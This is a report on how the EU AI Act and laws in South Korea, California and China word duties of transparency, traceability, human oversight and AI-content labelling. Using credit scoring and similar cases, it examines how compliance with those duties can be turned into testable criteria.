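# Transparency, traceability and human oversight duties in AI laws, and how compliance can be tested

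## The three duties, whom they bind and when they apply

Laws on artificial intelligence commonly place three duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems. *Transparency* means giving usable information about a system to the people who deploy it, are affected by it or inspect it. *Traceability* means being able to reconstruct what a system did, and which version, data and settings produced the result. *Human oversight* means that people monitor a system and can override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes all three duties. They are strictest for *high-risk* systems, meaning AI in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and in certain products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I.

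For example, a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system scores each consumer loan application, and a loan officer then grants or refuses the loan. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. The software company is the *provider* because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority.

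One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as the bank would be if its own data scientists had built the model. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide to deployers' duties that a deployer can also become a provider later. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary tool to a high-risk purpose. A bank that began ranking loan applicants with a general document-analysis tool would take on all of a provider's duties. Since a 2026 amendment, the original maker must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its tool must not be changed into a high-risk system.

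### What the vendor owes and what the bank owes

The European Commission publishes the Act article by article on its AI Act Service Desk website, and five of those articles matter most here. The vendor's work begins with Article 11, on technical documentation. Before it places the system on the market, the vendor must write documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities what they need to assess it, and must then keep it up to date. Annex IV contains the list of contents. For the credit system these include:

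- the version, and how it relates to earlier versions;
- the main design choices, and what the model optimises for;
- where the training data came from, and how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- an assessment of the human oversight measures that the system needs;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements;
- test logs and test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign.

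Smaller companies may provide the same elements in a simplified form.

Article 12, on record-keeping, requires the vendor to build the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the vendor's monitoring of the product after the sale and the bank's monitoring of its daily operation. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit-scoring software, so the vendor must decide which events are relevant.

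The transparency duty in Article 13 requires the vendor to design the system so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to give the bank instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metric used to measure it, and circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people and the input data the system needs. For example, if the vendor trained the model on salaried employees and knows that it ranks self-employed applicants less accurately, the instructions should include that. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how the bank can collect, store and read the logs.

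Article 14 requires human oversight through measures that the vendor builds into the system and measures that the vendor identifies in advance for the bank to carry out. The loan officer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret the score correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The officer must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the credit case, the vendor might build a screen that displays the main factors behind a score and a button that overrides it. It might also recommend that a second officer, whom only the bank can provide, review borderline refusals.

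Article 26 sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for the job. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, suspend that use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system. The vendor's instructions for use are written for the bank's staff, and Article 13 gives applicants no right to see them.

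Two of these duties work differently for a bank than for, for example, an employer that sorts job applications automatically. The Act treats the bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal-governance rules of EU financial services law. The bank stores the logs with the documentation it already keeps under financial law. An examiner who wants to know how the bank monitors its scoring system may therefore have to start with general governance documents, which need not include any measurements of the system.

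### Who checks

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*. *Article 43*, in the annotated edition of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the legal definition of this as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Who carries it out depends on the use. For credit scoring and every other Annex III use outside biometrics, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which involves no outside body.

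Internal control has three steps, listed in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design and development process and its monitoring of the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. So the credit vendor writes the file, judges whether the file demonstrates compliance, and then declares that it does. The rigour of the procedure depends on the checks the vendor chooses to run.

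Providers of biometric systems must have them assessed by a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a Member State has designated, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. For AI in a regulated product such as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. The Commission can move credit scoring and the other uses now assessed through internal control to assessment by a notified body, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors.

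A system also needs a new assessment if someone substantially modifies it. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider that expects its credit model to keep adjusting to new repayment data therefore has good reason to describe the permitted adjustments before the first sale, and to keep records showing that later changes stayed within them.

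After a system is sold, a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that polices products on the market, takes over inspection. When a regulated bank uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, Article 74 gives this role to the national financial supervisor, though a Member State may name another authority. The authority can require the provider to give it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. It can obtain the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess conformity, and has already exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. The quality of the provider's documentation therefore affects how soon the authority may ask for the code.

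If one company makes both the scoring system and the general-purpose model it runs on, such as a large language model, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises that company alone. Under the exception for financial institutions, the financial supervisor still oversees a bank's own system. A bank that buys the system from such a company also stays under national supervision as a deployer, so two authorities may examine the same product.

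### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them, chiefly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the general date in place for most other parts of the Act.

| Date | What begins to apply |
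|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The disclosure duties of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, credit scoring among them |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices |

Article 50 covers a different kind of transparency from Article 13. It requires, among other things, that people be told when they are talking to a machine, and that providers mark synthetic images, sound, video and text. If the bank's website has a chatbot that answers questions about loans, the disclosure duty for that chatbot already applies, while the duties for the scoring system behind it will not apply for another year. When the Omnibus took effect, the law firm COBALT warned clients not to overlook this difference.

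The two kinds also apply to different ranges of systems. Wagner, Wittmann and Borg (2025) analysed the Act's requirements from a requirements-engineering perspective in *A critical look at the EU AI Act's requirements and affected systems*. They concluded that some transparency requirements apply to a wide range of systems, but the most demanding ones, including those on explaining and interpreting outputs, apply only to a narrow, predefined set. That set includes credit scoring but would normally exclude the chatbot, which is used only to answer general questions.

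The Digital Omnibus also makes a concession for existing systems. If the vendor lawfully sells or puts into service at least one unit of its scoring system before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end date for a private bank's system. A vendor relying on it has a practical reason to keep good version records, because it can show that the design has not changed significantly only if it can show exactly what the design was on the relevant day. It is not obvious whether retraining the model on a new year's loans would count as a significant change.

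### Requirement, acceptance criterion, test and trace link

Software engineers have more exact terms for duties than lawyers do. A *requirement* is a statement of what the software must do. For example, the vendor's engineers might read Article 12 and write a requirement that the system record the time, the model version, the input values and the score each time it scores an application.

An *acceptance criterion* is a condition, set in advance, that decides whether the software meets the requirement. For the logging requirement, it could be that after 1,000 applications the log holds exactly 1,000 entries, no entry has an empty field, and every recorded score equals the score on the loan officer's screen. This is also an *executable criterion*, which means it is exact enough that two competent people, or a program, get the same result when they apply it to the same system. "The log is sufficiently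 detailed" is not executable because two competent people could disagree about the same log.

A *test* is the procedure that applies the criterion to the actual software. Here a program submits 1,000 invented applications, compares the log with what the screen displayed, and reports pass or fail. If 998 entries are complete and two lack a model version, the system fails. The engineers set the criterion beforehand, so nobody needs to discuss whether 998 is good enough.

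A *trace link* is a recorded connection between a legal duty, a software requirement, the code that meets it and the test that checks it. The vendor's project files would link the logging requirement to Article 12, to the source file that writes the log and to the test with the 1,000 applications. A programmer who rewrites that file can then see which test to run again and which duty the change could affect. A compliance officer can start from the article and see whether any test covers it.

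Passing this test shows that the system meets the vendor's requirement. A person must judge separately whether that requirement adequately reflects Article 12, which does not mention model versions or loan officers' screens. A supervisor could reasonably object that the log should also record whether the officer overrode the score, and a perfect result on the existing test would not refute that objection.

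"Traceability" is similarly ambiguous. Lawyers who read Article 12 use it to mean reconstructing a past decision. If an applicant whom the bank refused in March complains in October, the bank wants to establish which version of the model ran, on which inputs, with what score, and what the officer did with it. A deployer that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would no longer have them. Software engineers often mean requirements traceability, the chain of links from duty to code to test, which exists before the system scores any applicants.

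In this report, *traceability* means being able to reconstruct what a system did, and *trace links* are the chain from each duty to the test that checks it. A vendor can have one without the other. It may log every decision but have no record of which test, if any, checks the override button, or it may have a complete set of trace links and discover after a complaint that the bank using its system deleted the March logs. Article 12 covers only reconstruction. Annex IV comes closer to requiring trace links, because it calls for test reports and the metrics behind the claim of compliance, but it does not oblige the vendor to link each duty to a particular test.

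The Act requires the credit vendor to show, through its own assessment, that its system meets the duties. Apart from a few fixed requirements, such as six months of logs, the Act does not set the result a system must achieve to pass a check.

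## How laws and guidelines word the duties

Laws and guidelines on AI differ in how much they leave for an engineer to decide. The loosest are voluntary principles, while a Chinese standard sets a label's height as a percentage of the image it appears on. The credit-scoring vendor could write a test for almost any of these texts, but for most it would have to choose the pass condition itself.

### Non-binding principles

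In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) lists them as human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines treat traceability as part of transparency and ask organisations to document their data and processes "to the best possible standard". An engineer can check that the documentation exists, and perhaps that it names every data set, but nobody can check that it is the best possible.

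McCormack and colleagues based their interviews with fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK on the seven requirements. All fifteen worked for companies that use AI in their core business. Thirteen said that explaining what a model does was a key challenge, eleven complained that there were no AI-specific standards for trustworthiness, and eight said they lacked tools to assess a system. The researchers recruited through their own networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers, so the numbers do not show how common these problems are. But the complaints fit the text of the guidelines, which names qualities a system should have but gives no way to measure them.

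The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in the same year and revised them in 2024. On transparency, they call for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", which gives an engineer little guidance. They are more useful on traceability because they list what an organisation should be able to trace: data sets, processes and decisions made during the system's life. The vendor could pick one loan score at random and check whether it can produce records of all three.

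The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It phrases its recommendations as outcomes, for example that processes for human oversight are "defined, assessed, and documented". An auditor can therefore ask for a description of the process and a record of its assessment. But the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a bank could satisfy that wording by describing a weak oversight process, assessing it and accepting the result.

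### General duties in statutes

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are binding, and once they apply, authorities can fine a provider that breaches them. But their opening sentences are hardly more exact than the principles. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also calls for "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" but sets no scale or minimum.

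The article then gives a more concrete list of what the instructions for use must contain, with twelve entries counting sub-points. A program could check that the credit vendor's instructions include its name and contact details, the system's purpose, an accuracy figure with its metric, and the hardware the system needs. The article also requires the information to be "correct", so an engineer with the test data could rerun the accuracy test. If the accuracy is 81% in the instructions but 74% in the rerun, the instructions are wrong. Article 13 sets no minimum accuracy, so the rerun can't show whether 81% is good enough for refusing people loans.

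Six of the twelve entries apply only "where applicable", "when appropriate", "where relevant" or "if any". One of the six is the system's performance for particular groups of people. If the instructions don't mention self-employed applicants, a program can report the omission, but a person has to decide whether the vendor should have included them.

Article 14 is harder to test because much of it concerns what people understand. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and the loan officers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. Two of these, overriding an output and stopping the system, are actions on the software. A tester can press the stop button and see what happens, but the vendor must first define the "safe state" in which the system has to halt. For credit scoring, a safe state might mean that no half-processed application goes out as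 a refusal. Inspecting the code cannot show whether the officers can do the other three, which are understanding the system's limits, staying aware of automation bias and interpreting the output correctly.

Because Article 14 uses the word "enabled", a vendor could argue that it has complied even if no officer has ever overruled a score, as long as the officers had what they needed to do so. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two people confirm certain biometric identifications.

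South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Its strictest duties on everyday uses apply to "high-impact" AI, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes as AI that significantly affects human life, safety or fundamental rights. The act lists loan screening as a high-impact use, so it would cover the credit vendor if the vendor sold its system in Korea.

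The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares the Korean duties with the European ones. The Korean list covers human oversight in a single item, "human management and supervision of high-impact AI", while the AI Act has a full article on it. An engineer could check that a named person has the job and that this person's account has permission to stop the system. The Korean phrase doesn't list what the person must understand or be able to do, so the criteria for checking competence would have to come from another source. Operators must also prepare and keep documents that verify their safety and reliability measures, and an inspector can ask to see these.

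Korea's duty to explain is more specific about what an explanation must contain. According to FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, an operator must explain the system's outputs and the criteria behind them, and give an overview of the training data, "as far as technically possible". The vendor can make a checklist of those three items. Because of the qualifier, though, a company that scores loans with a large neural network may be able to comply while explaining much less than one that uses a simple table of points, which can explain every score and therefore must. Applicants have just as much reason to want an explanation in either case.

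An engineer who tests compliance against Korea's AI statute alone would probably be using the wrong text, because ministry rules also define the duties. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, describes how the responsible ministry "recalibrated" the act through rulemaking, including the definition of high-impact AI, the operators' duties and the transparency obligations. The National Information Society Agency also published practical guidelines on high-impact and generative AI on the day the act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

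### "Meaningful information" in court

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine makes a significant decision about them. A loan applicant, for example, can have this right under the GDPR, but Article 13 of the AI Act gives the applicant no such right. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the GDPR's phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

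The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The company later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which could not explain the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so because it considered the information already given sufficient. CK went back to court, where the judges had to determine exactly what the company must hand over.

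They appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify the information. This comes close to an executable criterion, because anyone with the list could put CK's data through the formula and check whether it produced her score.

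The Court of Justice held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept information on how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result.

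An engineer can test this kind of explanation. Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant that it would have granted the loan if her income had been €34,000 instead of €30,000. The engineer loads the version of the model that scored her, changes only the income and looks at the result. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation does not describe what the system did. If the result changes, the explanation is true, but it may still leave out a factor that mattered more. The test also does not show whether the applicant understood the explanation.

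The ruling therefore separates understanding an explanation from being able to check it. The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her score, but few customers could have followed it. A customer can follow the kind of explanation the Court calls for, but she has to take the company's word that it is accurate or find someone with access to the model who can check it.

A lender that uses human review may still fall under this rule. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 the same court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision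 that generally denied access in such cases. Its interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July 2026, define more exactly the disclosure that Article 50 of the AI Act requires for the bank's chatbot, but they are not binding. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that, under the guidelines, the notice should appear at the very first interaction. A plain sentence at the start of the session or a permanent badge beside the input field would be enough, but calling the chatbot an "assistant" or putting the notice in the terms and conditions would not. The bank can automate most of this check with a program that opens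 a new chat on each type of device and fails the system if no notice is visible before the first answer. Someone still has to judge whether a new wording is plain enough.

### California's definition of human involvement

A California regulation defines what counts as human review. The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted it on 24 July 2025, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved it on 22 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*. Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's announcement *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

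The rules under California's privacy law cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including decisions about jobs, housing and lending. A business that uses such technology must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain the logic and the outcome. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions. Much of a bank's loan data falls outside the law because a federal financial privacy law covers it, so a company that uses software to rank job applicants is a better example than a bank.

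Software substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* states that involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

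To check recruiters' knowledge, the company can show them rankings and ask what the rankings mean. To check their authority, a tester can log in with a recruiter's account and try to move a rejected applicant to the interview list. Review is the hardest to establish, because a log can show that the recruiter opened the application and kept it on the screen for forty seconds, but not that the recruiter thought about it.

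Many commenters on the draft found the definition vague, some fearing that it required too much and others too little. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises the comments and the agency's replies. Some commenters wanted the reviewer to consider only "necessary" information, arguing that "relevant" is subjective and might include more than anyone could read. The agency kept "relevant" and replied that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information. Others wanted the rule to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources because of the risk of automation bias. The agency replied that analysing the output already includes spending the necessary time on it.

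The agency called its definition "a clear performance-based standard". Engineers normally use that term for a standard that specifies a result but not how to achieve it, such as a requirement that a door withstand fire for thirty minutes. California's definition has no comparable threshold, such as a minimum time per case or a share of wrong rankings that the reviewer must catch, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a recruiter who spends twenty seconds on each applicant complies. It is still easier to test than Article 14 of the AI Act, because it requires the reviewer to review the output, whereas Article 14 requires only that people be able to oversee the system.

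The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to its other requirements, whereas in California a company that shows enough human involvement avoids the duties on automated decisions altogether. The California agency's first draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, and critics objected when the agency removed that wording. They argued that a company could now avoid the duties through a person's "glancing involvement", and that businesses had used the same tactic against New York City's law on hiring software. The agency replied that a business cannot certify itself out of coverage, because using covered technology without complying would break the law. That is true, but the company is the first to judge its own reviewers, and it has a financial reason to judge them generously.

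The California Privacy Protection Agency knew of the European ruling on credit scores, which its *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025) lists among the materials added to the file, but it treated trade secrets differently. A Californian business may leave them out of its explanation, while a European company has to submit them to an authority or a court.

### Marking AI-generated content in the EU and China

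The EU and China both require makers of generative AI to mark its output, but they word the duty very differently. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", a qualification that AI News' *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* highlights. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

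The article does not specify a format for the mark. A provider can run its own detector on its own images and report that it found the mark, but an outsider cannot tell from the law what to look for. The article also leaves "robust" open, so the provider has to decide whether the mark should survive compression, cropping or a screenshot, and how often.

A code of practice fills part of this gap. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), providers should use "multilayered" machine-readable marking, with more than one kind of mark on the same output, and deployers should label deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts. A provider that follows the code therefore has something more definite to test, since a file with only one mark falls short. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission (2026) and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate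 compliance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidelines also discuss alternatives.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities issued China's labelling measures in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. They require both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. Under the standard, the visible label on an image must be at an edge or corner, contain the words for "AI" and "generated" or "synthetic", and have characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. A video's label must have the same relative height and stay on screen for at least two seconds. The hidden label is a metadata entry named "AIGC", with fields for whether the content is AI-generated, who produced it and its identification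 number, and further fields for the platform that distributes it.

| Feature of a generated image | EU, Article 50(2) | China, GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Not required of the provider; deployers must disclose deepfakes under a separate paragraph | Text at an edge or corner, at least 5% of the shortest side in height |
| Hidden mark | Machine-readable and detectable, in no named format | Metadata entry with named fields |
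| Survival after editing | "Robust", as far as technically feasible | No survival test |
| Who can run the check | Someone with a detector that recognises the provider's mark | Anyone with the file and the standard |

A program can apply most of the Chinese standard. For an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels, it finds the label by text recognition and fails the image if the characters are less than 50 pixels high or if a required metadata field is missing. Two engineers who run this check on the same file should get the same result. South Korea's act is closer to the European wording. It requires a clear notice on AI-generated sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from human-made content, as Cooley reports, and a program cannot decide what people will find hard to distinguish.

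The Chinese standard is exact, but checking its measurable requirements has limits. A label can be 50 pixels high and almost invisible because it is white on a pale sky, so a person still has to judge whether it meets the further requirement to be conspicuous. The metadata can be complete but false, for instance if someone adds the entry to a genuine photograph to discredit it. The measures also let a provider omit the visible label when a user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling, as long as the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Someone checking images found online cannot distinguish such a case from a violation.

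The largest gap concerns marks that are lost after the file leaves the generator. A screenshot usually discards the metadata, and cropping can remove a label in the corner. The Chinese measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously. They encourage but do not require providers to add digital watermarks, which are hidden in the image itself and can survive some editing. A generator whose only hidden mark is the metadata entry can therefore pass every check in the standard. In Europe the same generator could breach Article 50(2) if a more durable mark was technically feasible at a reasonable cost, but a regulator would have to argue that it was, because the law sets no threshold.

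## Why legal wording cannot be run as a test

The credit vendor's engineers could test their log with 1,000 invented applications because they had chosen the pass condition themselves. To test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, they would have to make decisions that the legislature left open. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains why many of these decisions are hard, and Article 14's wording contains examples.

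### What an engineer has to decide

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no threshold for effectiveness. Suppose the vendor hides 100 wrong scores among the applications that loan officers review, and the officers catch 70. Two engineers can agree on that count and still disagree about whether the oversight is effective. The aim of oversight under the article is to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But a bank could nearly always catch a few more errors by adding another reviewer, so "minimise" gives the bank no point at which it can stop adding them.

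A single number for all systems would not fit the article either, because oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A bank that uses one scoring model for €300 overdrafts and €300,000 mortgages might accept 70 caught errors for the overdrafts and insist on 95 for the mortgages. The article gives no method for turning the three factors into a pass mark. Context can also change what an engineer should measure. Langer and colleagues note that someone overseeing an autonomous vehicle may have to stay vigilant for long periods, while someone overseeing credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning. A test of reaction times would make sense only for the vehicle.

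Other words in the article, such as "remain aware" and "properly understand", describe a state of mind. An engineer cannot measure awareness and has to use a sign of it, such as quiz results or the number of times an officer overrides the system. Both signs can mislead. An officer may answer every question about automation bias correctly in January and by March accept every score without opening the file. An officer who accepts 99% of the scores may be relying on the machine too much, or may be working with a good model. The word "remain" also suggests that one measurement is not enough, and Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often a company should re-examine its oversight.

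For some goals, people disagree about the right answer. Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, including protection against discrimination, and Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. For example, 100 older and 100 younger people apply for loans, and 80 of the older and 60 of the younger would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those 140 people. It passes a test that requires equal treatment of everyone who would repay, but fails one that requires equal approval rates, because it approves 80% of the older group and 60% of the younger. To pass the second test, the bank would have to refuse some older people who would repay or lend to some younger people who would not.

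Both fairness tests can be run, but Article 14 does not specify which one to use. The bank also lacks some of the data for the equal-treatment test, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Even exact wording would leave one difficulty, because Article 14 divides oversight between the vendor and the bank. The vendor can test its override button, but it assesses the system before the sale, when it does not know which officers will use the button or how many applications they will handle in an hour. The bank can test its officers but cannot redesign the screen. If the officers miss 30 of the 100 wrong scores, the cause might be a confusing screen, poor training or a lack of time. The vendor's tests and the bank's tests could both succeed while the combination fails, for instance if the vendor tested the screen with experienced officers and the bank employs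 mostly new ones.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers can get very different results from the same law, even when it sets an exact threshold. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by asking third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point to write code that applies speed limits.

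Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which researchers gave students speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, recorded during an hour-long commute, and a second data set with realistic speed limits. The students had two weeks, and one group was told to implement "the letter of the law". The researchers also wrote a detailed specification for some of the students, had a computer scientist and an attorney check it, and explained it aloud to one group.

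Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes a study in which 52 programmers, each working alone, wrote programs that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The programs' output ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programs could differ this much because a speed limit does not define what counts as one offence. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the car stays three miles per hour above the limit for ten minutes. One program issues 600 tickets, another issues one for the whole ten minutes, and a third issues none because it allows a small tolerance, as most police officers do. All three compare the speed with the limit correctly. The students also had to decide whether a longer violation was more serious. On hills, the car went over the limit even with the cruise control set to it, so a program without any tolerance would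 have fined a driver who was trying to comply.

Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads where their own programs enforced the law. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all said no except one, who would agree if she could exempt herself.

The range from no tickets to one per reading probably overstates how much programmers with the same instructions would disagree, because the groups had different instructions. A group that must enforce the letter of the law will issue more tickets. The experiment also covered only one commute, and the students had no legal training.

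But the students had exact measurements of the regulated conduct and a legal number to compare them with, and engineers working on Article 14 have neither. Even if the AI Act required loan officers to catch 90 of 100 wrong scores, the vendor would still have to decide whether an officer who notices an error but approves the loan anyway has caught it, and whether two errors in one application count once or twice. The researchers concluded that programmers' choices can vary widely unless the responsible authority takes precautions, such as writing a software specification and testing rigorously.

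*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with an EU rule on road transport. The rule limits daily driving time to nine hours, or to ten hours at most twice a week. A program has to calculate driving time from the vehicle's speed, the activity of the motor and whether the driver has inserted a card, and the programmer has to decide which combinations of these count as driving. For example, ten minutes in a traffic jam with the engine running might or might not count as driving.

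For some laws, programmers can compare their program's output with an official result. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) took Italy's electoral law as enacted and applied every reading that an algorithm could follow to the complete data from the 2022 general election. In such a case the official outcome can confirm one reading, as *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes in its survey of related work. Other projects in that survey used court judgments or an official test suite for tax rules. Engineers have no comparable official results for Article 14, because its duties do not apply yet and no authority has ruled on which scoring systems comply.

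### What programmers did with a vague term

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which fifteen teams had to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells people which of their debts bankruptcy can cancel. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The statute has both exact and vague parts. One vague part allows bankruptcy to cancel student loans only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts have developed standards for deciding this, but the outcome is often hard to predict.

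None of the nine computer-science teams recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. Six copied it into their program and left the user to decide whether it applied. Two used a definition from disability law, which concerns employers. One left the phrase out, so its program treated all student loans as debts that bankruptcy cannot cancel.

All six mixed teams saw the problem, and five solved it by making the courts' standards stricter. For example, many law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, which was about $30,000 a year for a household of four. A program can easily compare an income with that figure, but courts have cancelled the loans of many people with incomes above it. The sixth team's program told users with student loans to consult a lawyer.

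The credit vendor could make either kind of mistake with Article 14. If it copies the wording into a form question, such as whether officers can oversee the system effectively, the result depends on who answers it. If it replaces the wording with something countable, it may test a different duty. One possible checklist item, from Langer and colleagues, is that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust the system too much. An auditor can verify this from a training record, but a record from two years ago does not show that the officer can "remain aware" of that tendency today. The law students' substitutes were stricter than the law, but a vendor choosing its own substitute has a commercial reason to prefer a more lenient one.

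Thirteen of the fifteen programs also got the precise part of the statute wrong, misrepresenting how its provisions fit together. Some never asked people who owed child support about their other debts. Yet 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their program to decide cases, while none of the six law students were. In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student learned how the code worked and wrote the final instructions as a series of "if" and "else if" conditions. There were only a few teams, all made up of students, so the proportions may not hold for professional developers. But the study suggests that having a lawyer on the team does not ensure that the code reflects the lawyer's understanding.

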